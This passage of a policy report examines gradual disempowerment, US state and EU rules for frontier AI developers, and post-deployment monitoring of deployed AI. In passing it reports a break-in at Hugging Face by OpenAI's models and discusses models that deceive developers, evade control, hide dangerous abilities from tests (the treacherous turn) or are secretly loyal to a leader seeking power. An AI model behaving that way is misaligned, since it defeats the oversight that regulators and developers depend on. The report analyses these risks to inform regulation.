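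Sahoo takes the 8% from studies of organisations that outsourced work and of people who lost skills while relying on AI. Nobody has measured the loss in a government that handed its work to AI, and governments can slow it by having staff practise working without AI, as airlines have pilots practise flying manually. How well societies can repair harm today is also uncertain. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* points out that the argument assumes institutions now serve people well enough to correct their mistakes. If they don't, societies may have less capacity for repair to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

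### Measuring human influence

The economic indicator with the longest record is labour's share of income. In the second quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 52.8% of the output of US businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, which covers all US income. It reports that workers received 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and that 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which they received less than half.

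The share's 11-point fall since 2000 is in the direction Kulveit and colleagues fear, and it makes the long stability they described look less secure, although they used yet another measure. AI can't have caused most of the fall, because the share has been declining for decades and GDN Online attributes this partly to weaker unions and globalisation.

The decline may now be speeding up. The share has fallen by an average of about 0.4 points a year since 2000, but it fell by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026. A single quarter proves little, since these figures vary a lot from quarter to quarter and statisticians often revise them. If the share kept falling that fast for several years, mostly in industries that had automated their work, AI would be a much more likely cause.

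Even then, the figure would show only that workers were getting a smaller share of income. The rest goes to profits, rents and interest, which people still receive, so a falling labour share could mean either that wealth is concentrating among fewer people or that humans are losing control. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, and counting the major business decisions that AI mostly makes and the money it spends without supervision. For culture, they propose tracking how much popular content comes mainly from AI, and for politics, how complicated laws have become, since people can't easily challenge laws they don't understand.

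There is much less data on delegated decisions. Sharma and colleagues found 13,172 conversations, less than 1% of their sample, in which users had handed Claude a moderate or severe share of their personal decisions or actions. Most concerned relationships, careers or money. This is some evidence about individuals, but very little about how many decisions banks and ministries have delegated, or how often their staff overrule the AI.

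### Evidence for and against accumulation

To tell whether damage is building up, we would need to know whether people are repairing harm as fast as it occurs. A rise in incidents wouldn't be enough evidence, because a society using more AI could have more incidents and still repair all the damage.

| What to observe | Evidence that damage is building up | Evidence that repair is keeping pace |
|---|---|---|
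| Recovery from similar disruptions | Each recovery takes longer than the last | Recoveries take the same time or get faster |
| Strikes and protests where AI does much of the work | They win fewer concessions than before | They win about as many |
| Labour's share of income | It falls fastest where companies use the most AI | It falls as fast where they use little |
| Staff who supervise AI decisions | They catch fewer of its errors each year | They catch errors and sometimes take work back |
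| People randomly assigned to use AI for a year or more | Their own judgement gets worse and stays worse after they stop | Their judgement holds up or soon recovers |

Recovery times are especially useful because they let us measure r without knowing where the breaking point is. In the simple model, the effect of a small extra shock halves in about seven months when r is 10%, and in about fourteen when r is 5%. A country could make a similar measurement by recording how long hospitals take to clear their backlogs after comparable computer failures, or how long trust in election officials takes to return after comparable fakes.

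Real disruptions are never identical, and a slow recovery might have a cause unrelated to AI, such as a shortage of nurses. Comparing countries would help, and would be easier if they differ as Jedlička expects. If hospitals recovered more slowly only in countries that had automated most of their administration, and the gap grew each year, that would be strong evidence for accumulation. If the heavily automated countries recovered faster, Kulveit and colleagues would have to explain why dependence on AI wasn't weakening repair there.

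## Rules for frontier developers and what they can catch

Comparing how quickly hospitals recover from computer failures takes years, and it only works if the hospitals do recover. Nobody could study a takeover or an engineered pandemic that way, because society might not recover from the first one. Governments therefore have to act before such a disaster happens, and the laws they have passed for this purpose mostly apply to a handful of AI companies.

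### Why regulate so few companies

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the first full case for focusing regulation on the companies that train the most capable models. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such rules would cover.

The argument starts from how hard it is to know what a new model can do. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more training, but particular skills can appear suddenly, and nobody can test for all of them. Users also discover abilities after release. For example, early language models solved harder problems once people told them to reason step by step. Safeguards don't fully solve the problem, because users keep finding ways around them.

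Dangerous abilities can also spread quickly. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, which meant many more people could misuse such a model than build one. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model that year, users posted the parameters online within a week, against Meta's terms.

Rules for particular industries would miss much of this danger. A health regulator can inspect hospitals that use AI, but not a criminal who uses the same model to design a pathogen. The companies that train the models are much easier to find. American state laws now apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or basic calculations. That many operations would take 10,000 chips nearly four months, if each chip performed 10¹⁵ a second. Few companies can afford that, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide.

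Fines after the event are of little use when nobody can undo the harm. Anderljung and colleagues therefore discuss licences, which companies would need before releasing a frontier model and perhaps before developing one. Licensing might start at development because, even before a model's release, thieves can steal it and staff often use it. As a precedent, experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate even for test flights. But Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be too burdensome for the models of 2023, and they acknowledge that any such regime could slow useful research or let companies shape the rules in their own favour.

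The case also depends on frontier models staying expensive to train. Anderljung and colleagues write that if millions of people could afford to build one, governments might have to put more effort into regulating how people use AI and defending against attacks.

### Which models and companies the state laws cover

Three US states have passed very similar laws. California's governor signed *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety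 Measures Act*, or SB 315, most of which also takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Legal duties apply above this compute threshold. A company can therefore work out before training whether the law will apply, even though it can't yet know whether the model will be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues suggested computation as an initial way to identify models that might be dangerous, and expected regulators to refine it.

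Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York originally planned to cover models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers then switched to a revenue threshold, which brought the law closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

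The switch from spending to revenue matters for the decisive route. Suppose investors give a new company $5 billion, and it trains a very capable model that it never sells. It has no revenue, so it doesn't count as a large developer and doesn't have to publish a safety plan or tell the state about the risks of using the model internally. The original New York threshold, which depended on spending, would have fit this company better.

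### What counts as a catastrophe

The three laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
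- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The threshold for damage is far below an existential catastrophe, which is sensible because regulators could learn nothing from a law that applied only to extinction. But the list of causes is narrow. If a gang used AI to plan and carry out an attack on a power grid, and its members directed each step, the attack could kill thousands and still fall outside the list because the gang was supervising the model.

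The definition also fits coups poorly. A model secretly loyal to a company's leader could help that leader seize power without evading its user's control, designing a weapon or committing a crime unsupervised. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government. A president who legally replaced officials and soldiers with obedient AI would be preparing the kind of takeover that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, but the developer wouldn't have to assess that risk.

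### Safety plans, tests and reports

Under the state laws, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, reduces the risks and protects its models from theft. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside testers were involved.

The laws let each company decide which abilities are too dangerous and which tests to run. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Defenders can reply that nobody yet knows how to write good tests into law, and that published promises let researchers, customers and journalists compare companies. The promises also give the state something to enforce, so a company can no longer quietly drop one when a competitor gets ahead.

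Anderljung and colleagues proposed stricter rules, under which test results decide what happens to a model. A model with no sign of severe risk could go on sale as normal. If the results were unclear, the developer would watch it closely for perhaps a year. A model with both dangerous and valuable uses would need strong safeguards, such as checks on customers' identities. If nobody could make the risk acceptable, the developer would keep the model off the market and might have to delete it. They also wanted developers to repeat a lighter version of the assessment about every three months, in case users had found ways to make the model more capable.

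Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The table shows how the deadlines and some other duties differ.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
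| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three states, a company that learns of an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. For other incidents, the main weakness is the definition, under which theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury. California's lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm while revising the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

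The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is the sort of near miss that regulators would want to study, but OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it had nothing to report. There were no reported deaths or injuries, and no sign of a billion dollars in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Aviation investigators learn a great deal from near misses. Under a rule that requires reports only after deaths, regulators lose much of that information, and on the decisive route it might be too late to prevent a catastrophe by the time the first people die.

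### Audits and penalties

Companies mostly decide for themselves how to describe their safety work, so Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The company must also let the auditor see unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. This would let one outsider see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report.

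The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework, not whether its models are safe. If a framework calls for three tests and the company ran all three, the auditor can approve the company even if a fourth test would have revealed a serious danger. The audits are also annual, while some companies now release several models a year.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would earn that much in about ten minutes. Bad publicity or the loss of government contracts might deter a company more. The laws also protect employees who report serious dangers, but SB 53's special protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another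 team who discovered a hidden loyalty would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower protections.

None of the three laws gives officials a general power to stop a company from using or releasing a model because it is dangerous. New York and Illinois forbid large developers from operating frontier models in those states without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and the people to contact.

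### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also add models below that threshold, taking into account how many businesses and other users rely on them. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California makes companies publish their disclosures, while the EU has them report to regulators.

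The Act defines systemic risk to include harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and "society as a whole". It doesn't require 50 deaths in a single incident, so the Commission could in principle ask a developer about a widely used model that was making people more dependent or easier to manipulate. The Commission also has stronger powers, including requiring a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and fining it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

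The European rules are better suited than the American ones to harm that spreads through a popular model, though they still treat each model separately. They are less clearly suited to a model that is never released, because most of the developer's duties depend on placing a model on the European market. California's law is more explicit, requiring large developers to assess the risks of using a model internally whether or not they release it.

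### The proposals in Congress

The United States had no comparable federal law by late September 2026, though lawmakers had made several proposals, all aimed at replacing differing state rules with national ones.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, and one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return for the suspension, the draft would have required twice-yearly audits of leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

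In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among its cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill took its proposals from the larger draft. Developers would have to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and hire independent auditors, with duties that depend on the developer's size. As described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors' summary does not mention a power to block models.

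After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act and pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules could matter more for the decisive route than another report at release, because they would apply while a model was still inside the company. But none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

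Senate negotiators went further with a draft bill that would have given AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm (a duty of care) and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely route to legislation in 2026 but reported disputes over how far it should go. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

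A power to block models would fill the largest gap in the state laws. Officials can learn from audits and reports that a model is dangerous, but they then need a way to stop it. The power would still be only as good as the tests behind it, and it would help against internal deployment only if officials could use it before the developer planned a release. Because the federal proposals would also override state rules, a weak federal law could leave the public with less protection than California provides now.

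### Catching a decisive deployment in time

Rules for frontier developers are suited to preventing catastrophe from a single decisive deployment because such a deployment could begin in only a few places. How much the rules reduce the risk depends on how good the tests are and when companies run them.

In the earlier example, companies released twenty models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 18%. Suppose regulators can block any model that fails a test. If the test catches half the dangerous models before anyone uses them, the total risk falls to about 9.5%. If it catches 90%, the risk falls to about 2%. But if the 90% test happens just before public release, and half the danger comes from internal use before then, the total risk is about 10%, slightly worse than with the weaker test done early. With these numbers, testing before internal use instead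 of just before release reduces the risk more than raising the share of dangerous models caught from half to 90%.

The state laws only partly cover internal use. They define "deploy" as making a model available to someone outside the company, so the public report on a new model isn't due until release. Before then, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews risks when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months.

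Three months between summaries may be acceptable at the present pace, but it would be very long in a fast takeoff. If AI research made software progress eight times as fast, as in Forethought's median estimate, a company could make as much progress in three months as it now makes in two years. Even in the 15 days California allows for reporting an incident, it could make as much progress as it now makes in four months. By the time officials received an accurate report about a model, the company could already have replaced it with a much more powerful one.

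Deceptive models are even harder to catch, and if Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, tests could miss nearly all of the most dangerous ones. Tests of what a model can do are somewhat more robust than tests of how it tends to behave, because a developer can train a model hard on a task to find out whether it was hiding its ability. But the developer then learns only that the model could do harm, and someone still has to decide whether to use it.

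Rules can be useful even if they don't catch everything. A law can make careless companies behave more like careful ones, and a misaligned model's clumsy early attempts to cause harm may leave evidence that someone has to report. Rules could also reduce competitive pressure, because a company that wants to spend two months on tests has less to fear if its rivals must do the same. Present laws do little to reduce that pressure, since they set no minimum period or standard for testing.

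### Models outside the thresholds

A fixed compute threshold covers less as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and each year better methods halve the computation needed for the same abilities. In two years a company could train an equally dangerous model with 10²⁶ operations, and the state laws wouldn't cover it. If software research went eight times as fast, the same reduction would take three months.

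Legislators can lower the threshold, and from January 2027 a California agency must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. Defenders can also argue that larger models will gain a dangerous ability some time before small ones do, which gives people time to prepare. This argument holds for software flaws, which companies can fix in the meantime. It is less reassuring for pathogens, because a disease doesn't become less deadly when better models exist. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted governments to reduce that danger by having companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences.

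A small AI model that only designs toxins or pathogens is not a frontier model under these laws, however deadly its designs. Anderljung and colleagues excluded such models, arguing that rules aimed at weapons fit them better and that it is easier to hold someone responsible for deliberately building a dangerous tool. That division is reasonable, but a single release of such a model could still be decisive, so someone has to write and enforce the weapons rules.

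The thresholds also don't count the computation used to run a model after training. People can often get more from a model by letting it work longer, giving it tools or running it many times. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a serious attack each time it tries, and a computer can check whether the attack works. If the attempts are independent, a tester who runs the model ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no successful attack, while an attacker who runs it 300 times has about a 95% chance of finding one. Those 300 runs would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in the UK test. Testers therefore need to spend roughly what a serious attacker would spend, and to test again when running the model gets cheaper.

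The rules partly cover open-weight models. A developer that trains one above the threshold has the same duties as any other developer, but those duties do little about copies that people have already downloaded. Licence restrictions won't stop someone willing to break the law. Anderljung and colleagues generally value open release, but suggest holding back the most dangerous abilities until there is a safe way to release them, as security researchers keep a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. This depends on cooperation from developers in other countries, who may have no reason to wait.

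Rules for frontier developers can still give defenders time to prepare. If open-weight models are six months behind the leading ones, a good test of today's best closed model shows roughly what anyone will be able to download in six months. That warning is useful only if the developer shares the result and somebody acts on it.

Some of these problems would be smaller if duties depended on the company rather than the model. The law could require a company that spends billions on AI research to manage the risks of everything it builds, including small models trained to copy its large ones and models it uses only internally. Officials wouldn't have to change a technical threshold whenever training became more efficient. Current state laws use revenue to choose which companies to cover, but most of the duties still apply only to those companies' models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

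Spending on research and computers would be a better measure than revenue for this purpose, because it would cover a well-funded company with nothing to sell. It would not cover a small company that fine-tuned another developer's open-weight model, or a criminal who downloaded one. The California Legislature acknowledges in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require another law.

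### Harm that no single model causes

The rules have larger gaps on the diffuse route. Suppose 10,000 deployments each cause $1 million in damage over several years. The total is $10 billion, ten times the $1 billion threshold in the state laws, but no single incident comes near that threshold. If the same systems also left millions of people without work or made them easier to deceive, most of that harm wouldn't count as death, injury or property damage.

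The laws can fail to cover even a sudden disaster. If a faulty update disabled the AI in every hospital on the same day, far more than 50 people could die in what most people would call a single incident. But the developer would have no duty under these laws to assess that risk beforehand, because the model would have stopped working rather than helped to make a weapon, committed a crime or escaped human control.

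Lowering the thresholds would not fix this. The danger may lie in how the systems interact, as in the 2010 flash crash, or in how many institutions depend on them. A developer usually can't see either, because it knows its own customers but not how its rivals' models behave in the same bank. Even perfectly obedient models that are tested and audited every year could bring about the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

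Defenders of frontier rules mostly don't claim that these rules are enough on their own. Anderljung and colleagues present them as one part of a broader set of policies that includes rules for AI in particular settings, such as policing and vital infrastructure. Defenders can also point out that one repair to a shared model protects every customer, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery. Requiring developers to test for such faults before each large update, and to keep a safe earlier version ready, would reduce the risk of correlated failure without new inspectors in hospitals or banks.

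The same point applies to Christiano's "bang" scenario. The harm there occurs across many deployments, but if the misaligned systems came from three or four developers, tests at those companies could catch the problem before the systems spread. Frontier rules can do much less when the harm doesn't originate in the models, as when a government stops needing its citizens' taxes or companies would lose to rivals if they kept people in charge.

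## Monitoring of deployed AI and what it can catch

Suppose 200 European banks decide on loans with AI systems that all run on the same general-purpose model, and that model has a small bias. Among equally qualified applicants, the systems approve 80% of the majority but only 78% of one minority. If each bank gets 1,000 applications a year from each group, the bias leads each bank to turn down about 20 more minority applicants a year, or about 4,000 across all the banks.

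A bank that checked its own records would probably miss the 2-point bias. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap between approval rates varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, almost as large as the bias. Only about one bank in five would find a statistically significant gap, and that bank could still attribute it to chance. Combining all 200 banks' records reduces the standard deviation to 0.13 points, which makes a 2-point gap unmistakable.

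The developer might have found the bias before release by sending the model hundreds of thousands of test applications that differed only in the applicant's background. But it would have had to think of testing lending decisions for bias against that minority, and to guess what instructions each bank would add. On the diffuse route, harm can accumulate even if every product passes its tests, so much of the evidence appears only after deployment. Post-deployment monitoring is the systematic collection of evidence about how AI systems behave in use and how they affect people.

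### Incident databases

Public databases record events that went visibly wrong. The AI Incident Database covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, groups news articles about the same event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the two probably share many sources, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. The public can search both databases, but no one is required to act on the results.

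The AI Incident Database labels an event a "variant" if it has similar causes and harms to an earlier incident, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). This label may be the most useful feature of incident databases for tracking gradual harm. For example, if a newspaper exposed biased loans at one bank, editors could link later cases at other banks to the first.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analysed 1,901 incidents, warns that incident databases that rely on news reports miss whatever the media miss and over-represent large English-speaking companies. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 9,705 news articles to study how organisations respond to incidents, but could cover only responses that the media reported. Companies could report their own incidents, but according to *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), voluntary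 participation leads to under-reporting in critical infrastructure.

Slow harm is especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event to report. None of the incidents came from a child's own account.

Nobody knows what share of all harm the databases record, but for gradual harm it may be tiny. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a service with 100 million conversations a day would, in one hour, have more conversations that pose a severe risk to users' beliefs than there are incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*, although not every such conversation would do harm.

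### Europe's duties to monitor and report

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that built it, to "actively and systematically" collect data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*. High-risk uses include hiring, credit assessment and policing. The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds that, where relevant, providers should analyse how a system interacts with other AI, which could reveal dangers like those behind the 2010 flash crash. But it exempts sensitive operational data from police forces, so providers may learn little about how their systems perform in policing, one of the most important uses.

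Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises what the Commission's draft guidance counts as serious: deaths, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate and correct the fault, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. National authorities tell the Commission about every serious incident,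 so the Commission could notice similar incidents in several countries.

The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has room for a range of dates, which suits harm that lasts for months. But someone must first recognise a serious incident, and officials slowly forgetting how to check an AI system's work would not give anyone a reason to fill in the form.

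These duties have had little practical effect so far. The AI Act became generally applicable in August 2026, but an amendment had just postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment doesn't explicitly postpone the articles on monitoring and incident reports, but they cover few systems until the definition applies.

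Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that installed a loan system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. This is a serious gap for the diffuse route, because old systems add to the damage as much as new ones.

Preparations are also late. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* listed only eight countries that had notified their contact points, three provisionally, and the final guidance on incidents was still unpublished. By October, European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

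To avoid duplicate paperwork, the Act also divides reports between authorities. Financial companies already report major computer failures under another law. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft guidance would require an extra report from them only for violations of fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions. Similar rules apply to medical devices. If one faulty model crashed at some banks and discriminated at others, one authority might receive only the crash reports and another only the discrimination reports.

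### What developers can learn from usage

The developer of a widely used model can see patterns that none of its customers can. Anthropic's tool Clio, which Sharma and colleagues used, lets staff study conversations without reading them. An AI model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group without personal details. In one group of conversations, users asked 50 to 100 times per conversation for ready-to-send romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them.

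A developer that finds such a pattern can retrain the model or change its standing instructions. But outsiders learn only what the developer chooses to publish. Privacy rules also limited Sharma and colleagues to studying single transcripts. Their data came from Anthropic's consumer chatbot, so it would leave out the loan applications that banks' software sends to a model. Contracts with business customers may stop a developer from analysing those applications at all.

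### Identifying AI agents

Chat transcripts are less useful when AI agents act for people across many companies' websites. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses identifiers for agents and logs of what they do. An identifier could show a bank that it was dealing with an AI agent and who was responsible for it. If the agent misbehaved, the bank could block it, and investigators could use the logs to trace its actions at other companies.

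*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold enough information to classify an incident but not to explain it. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models would have committed developers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident as far as they could reconstruct it, but they may not be able to reconstruct much without logs.

US regulators needed almost five months to publish their full account of the flash crash, which lasted about half an hour. Creating a shared record of trading orders took years. The SEC ordered the exchanges to build one in 2012, and brokers began reporting to it only in 2020. AI agents work in many industries with no common regulator, so agreeing on a shared record for them would probably be harder. Attackers could also remove their agents' identifiers, unless websites refused to deal with unidentified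 agents.

### Studies that follow people over time

Logs of an AI system's actions don't show how its users changed. Li and colleagues want researchers to establish a suitable baseline, repeat their measurements, and follow people beyond a single session, which can help distinguish brief relief from lasting change. They cite a study in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness over a week. That is a benefit, but the finding doesn't show whether users would have more or fewer friends after a year.

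Detecting small effects takes large studies. Suppose a year of heavy AI use lowered people's scores on a test of judgement by a tenth of a standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, researchers would need 16/0.1², or 1,600, people in each of two groups to detect the change. If 30% dropped out, they would have to recruit about 4,600 people in total. One person would hardly notice an effect that small, but it could matter if it reached most of a country's officials.

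Companies would probably replace an AI model several times before a long-term study of it ended. Researchers can partly solve this by testing features that outlast any one model, such as long-term memory. Li and colleagues suggest comparing otherwise similar systems that have different memory settings or ways of responding. This also avoids the need for a comparison group of people who don't use AI, who become harder to find as more people adopt it.

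### From the first signal to a response

In the example of the 200 banks, a rejected applicant can't tell that anything is wrong, because she doesn't know how the bank treated anyone else. If every bank checks its records after a year, about 40 find a significant gap. If the model were fair, only about five would find one against the minority by chance. Each bank has little reason to raise the alarm based on its own result, but anyone who knew about all 40 would have a very good reason to do so.

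The harm is the same whoever built the loan systems, but who built them affects what a provider can monitor. If one company sold the same system to every bank, that company is the provider, and its monitoring could combine the banks' results. If each bank built its own system on the shared model, each bank is a provider and sees only its own customers.

The banks also need to know which applicants belong to the minority. The AI Act now lets banks process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect bias. But they can't pass the data to anyone else, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. They could probably still share totals. The US government already requires mortgage lenders to report applicants' race and the outcome of each application.

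A banking supervisor could request those totals from all 200 banks. If it asked after a year and took six months to collect and check them, the banks would by then have rejected about 6,000 people because of the bias. The banks might object that the two groups differ in ways the totals leave out. The supervisor could settle this by giving the systems pairs of test applications that differed only in the applicant's background. If the results confirmed the bias, the banks would have to report it, the developer could correct the model, and the banks could reconsider the people they had rejected.

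| Instrument | What it would record about the loans | Who would see it | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Nothing until someone publicises the bias | Anyone | Public pressure and links to similar cases |
| Provider's monitoring | Approval rates among its own customers | The provider | A correction to its system |
| Serious-incident report | A violation of rights, once a provider suspects its system | National authorities and the Commission | Official measures within seven days |
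| Developer's usage analysis | Banks' requests to the model, if contracts allow | The developer | A corrected model for every bank |
| Agent identifiers and logs | Each system's actions, and perhaps the model they share | Banks and investigators | Tracing or blocking a system |
| Long-term study | How rejection affects people's lives | Researchers | New rules, probably years later |
| Banking supervisor | Approval totals from all 200 banks | The supervisor | Tests, then orders to the banks |

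### Lessons from drugs and aircraft

Drug regulators have collected reports of side effects from doctors for decades, and most side effects still go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. At that rate, 1,000 cases produce 60 reports. If the number of reports later doubles to 120, the drug may have harmed twice as many people, or doctors may have reported 12% of cases instead of 6%. A rising count of AI incidents could likewise reflect more incidents or more complete reporting.

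Reports work best for rare, distinctive injuries. Doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects partly because the limb defects it caused were so unusual. Vioxx, a painkiller sold from 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks. These are already common among older people, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the drug. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with an older painkiller, naproxen, but Vioxx's maker, Merck, suggested that naproxen was protecting patients' hearts. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a comparison with a placebo showed that it was harmful. David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

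Loneliness, poor judgement and rejected loan applications are also common without AI, so gradual harm from AI will probably look more like Vioxx than thalidomide. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that searches existing insurance and medical records for signs of harm, so that it could rely less on doctors' reports. The supervisor who combines the banks' totals does much the same.

Aviation is better at learning from near misses. In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance to land and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

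In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation, which has since received about two million reports. NASA runs it and removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report within ten days. A similar system for AI could have helped the 40 banks, because each could have reported its gap without first admitting discrimination to a regulator.

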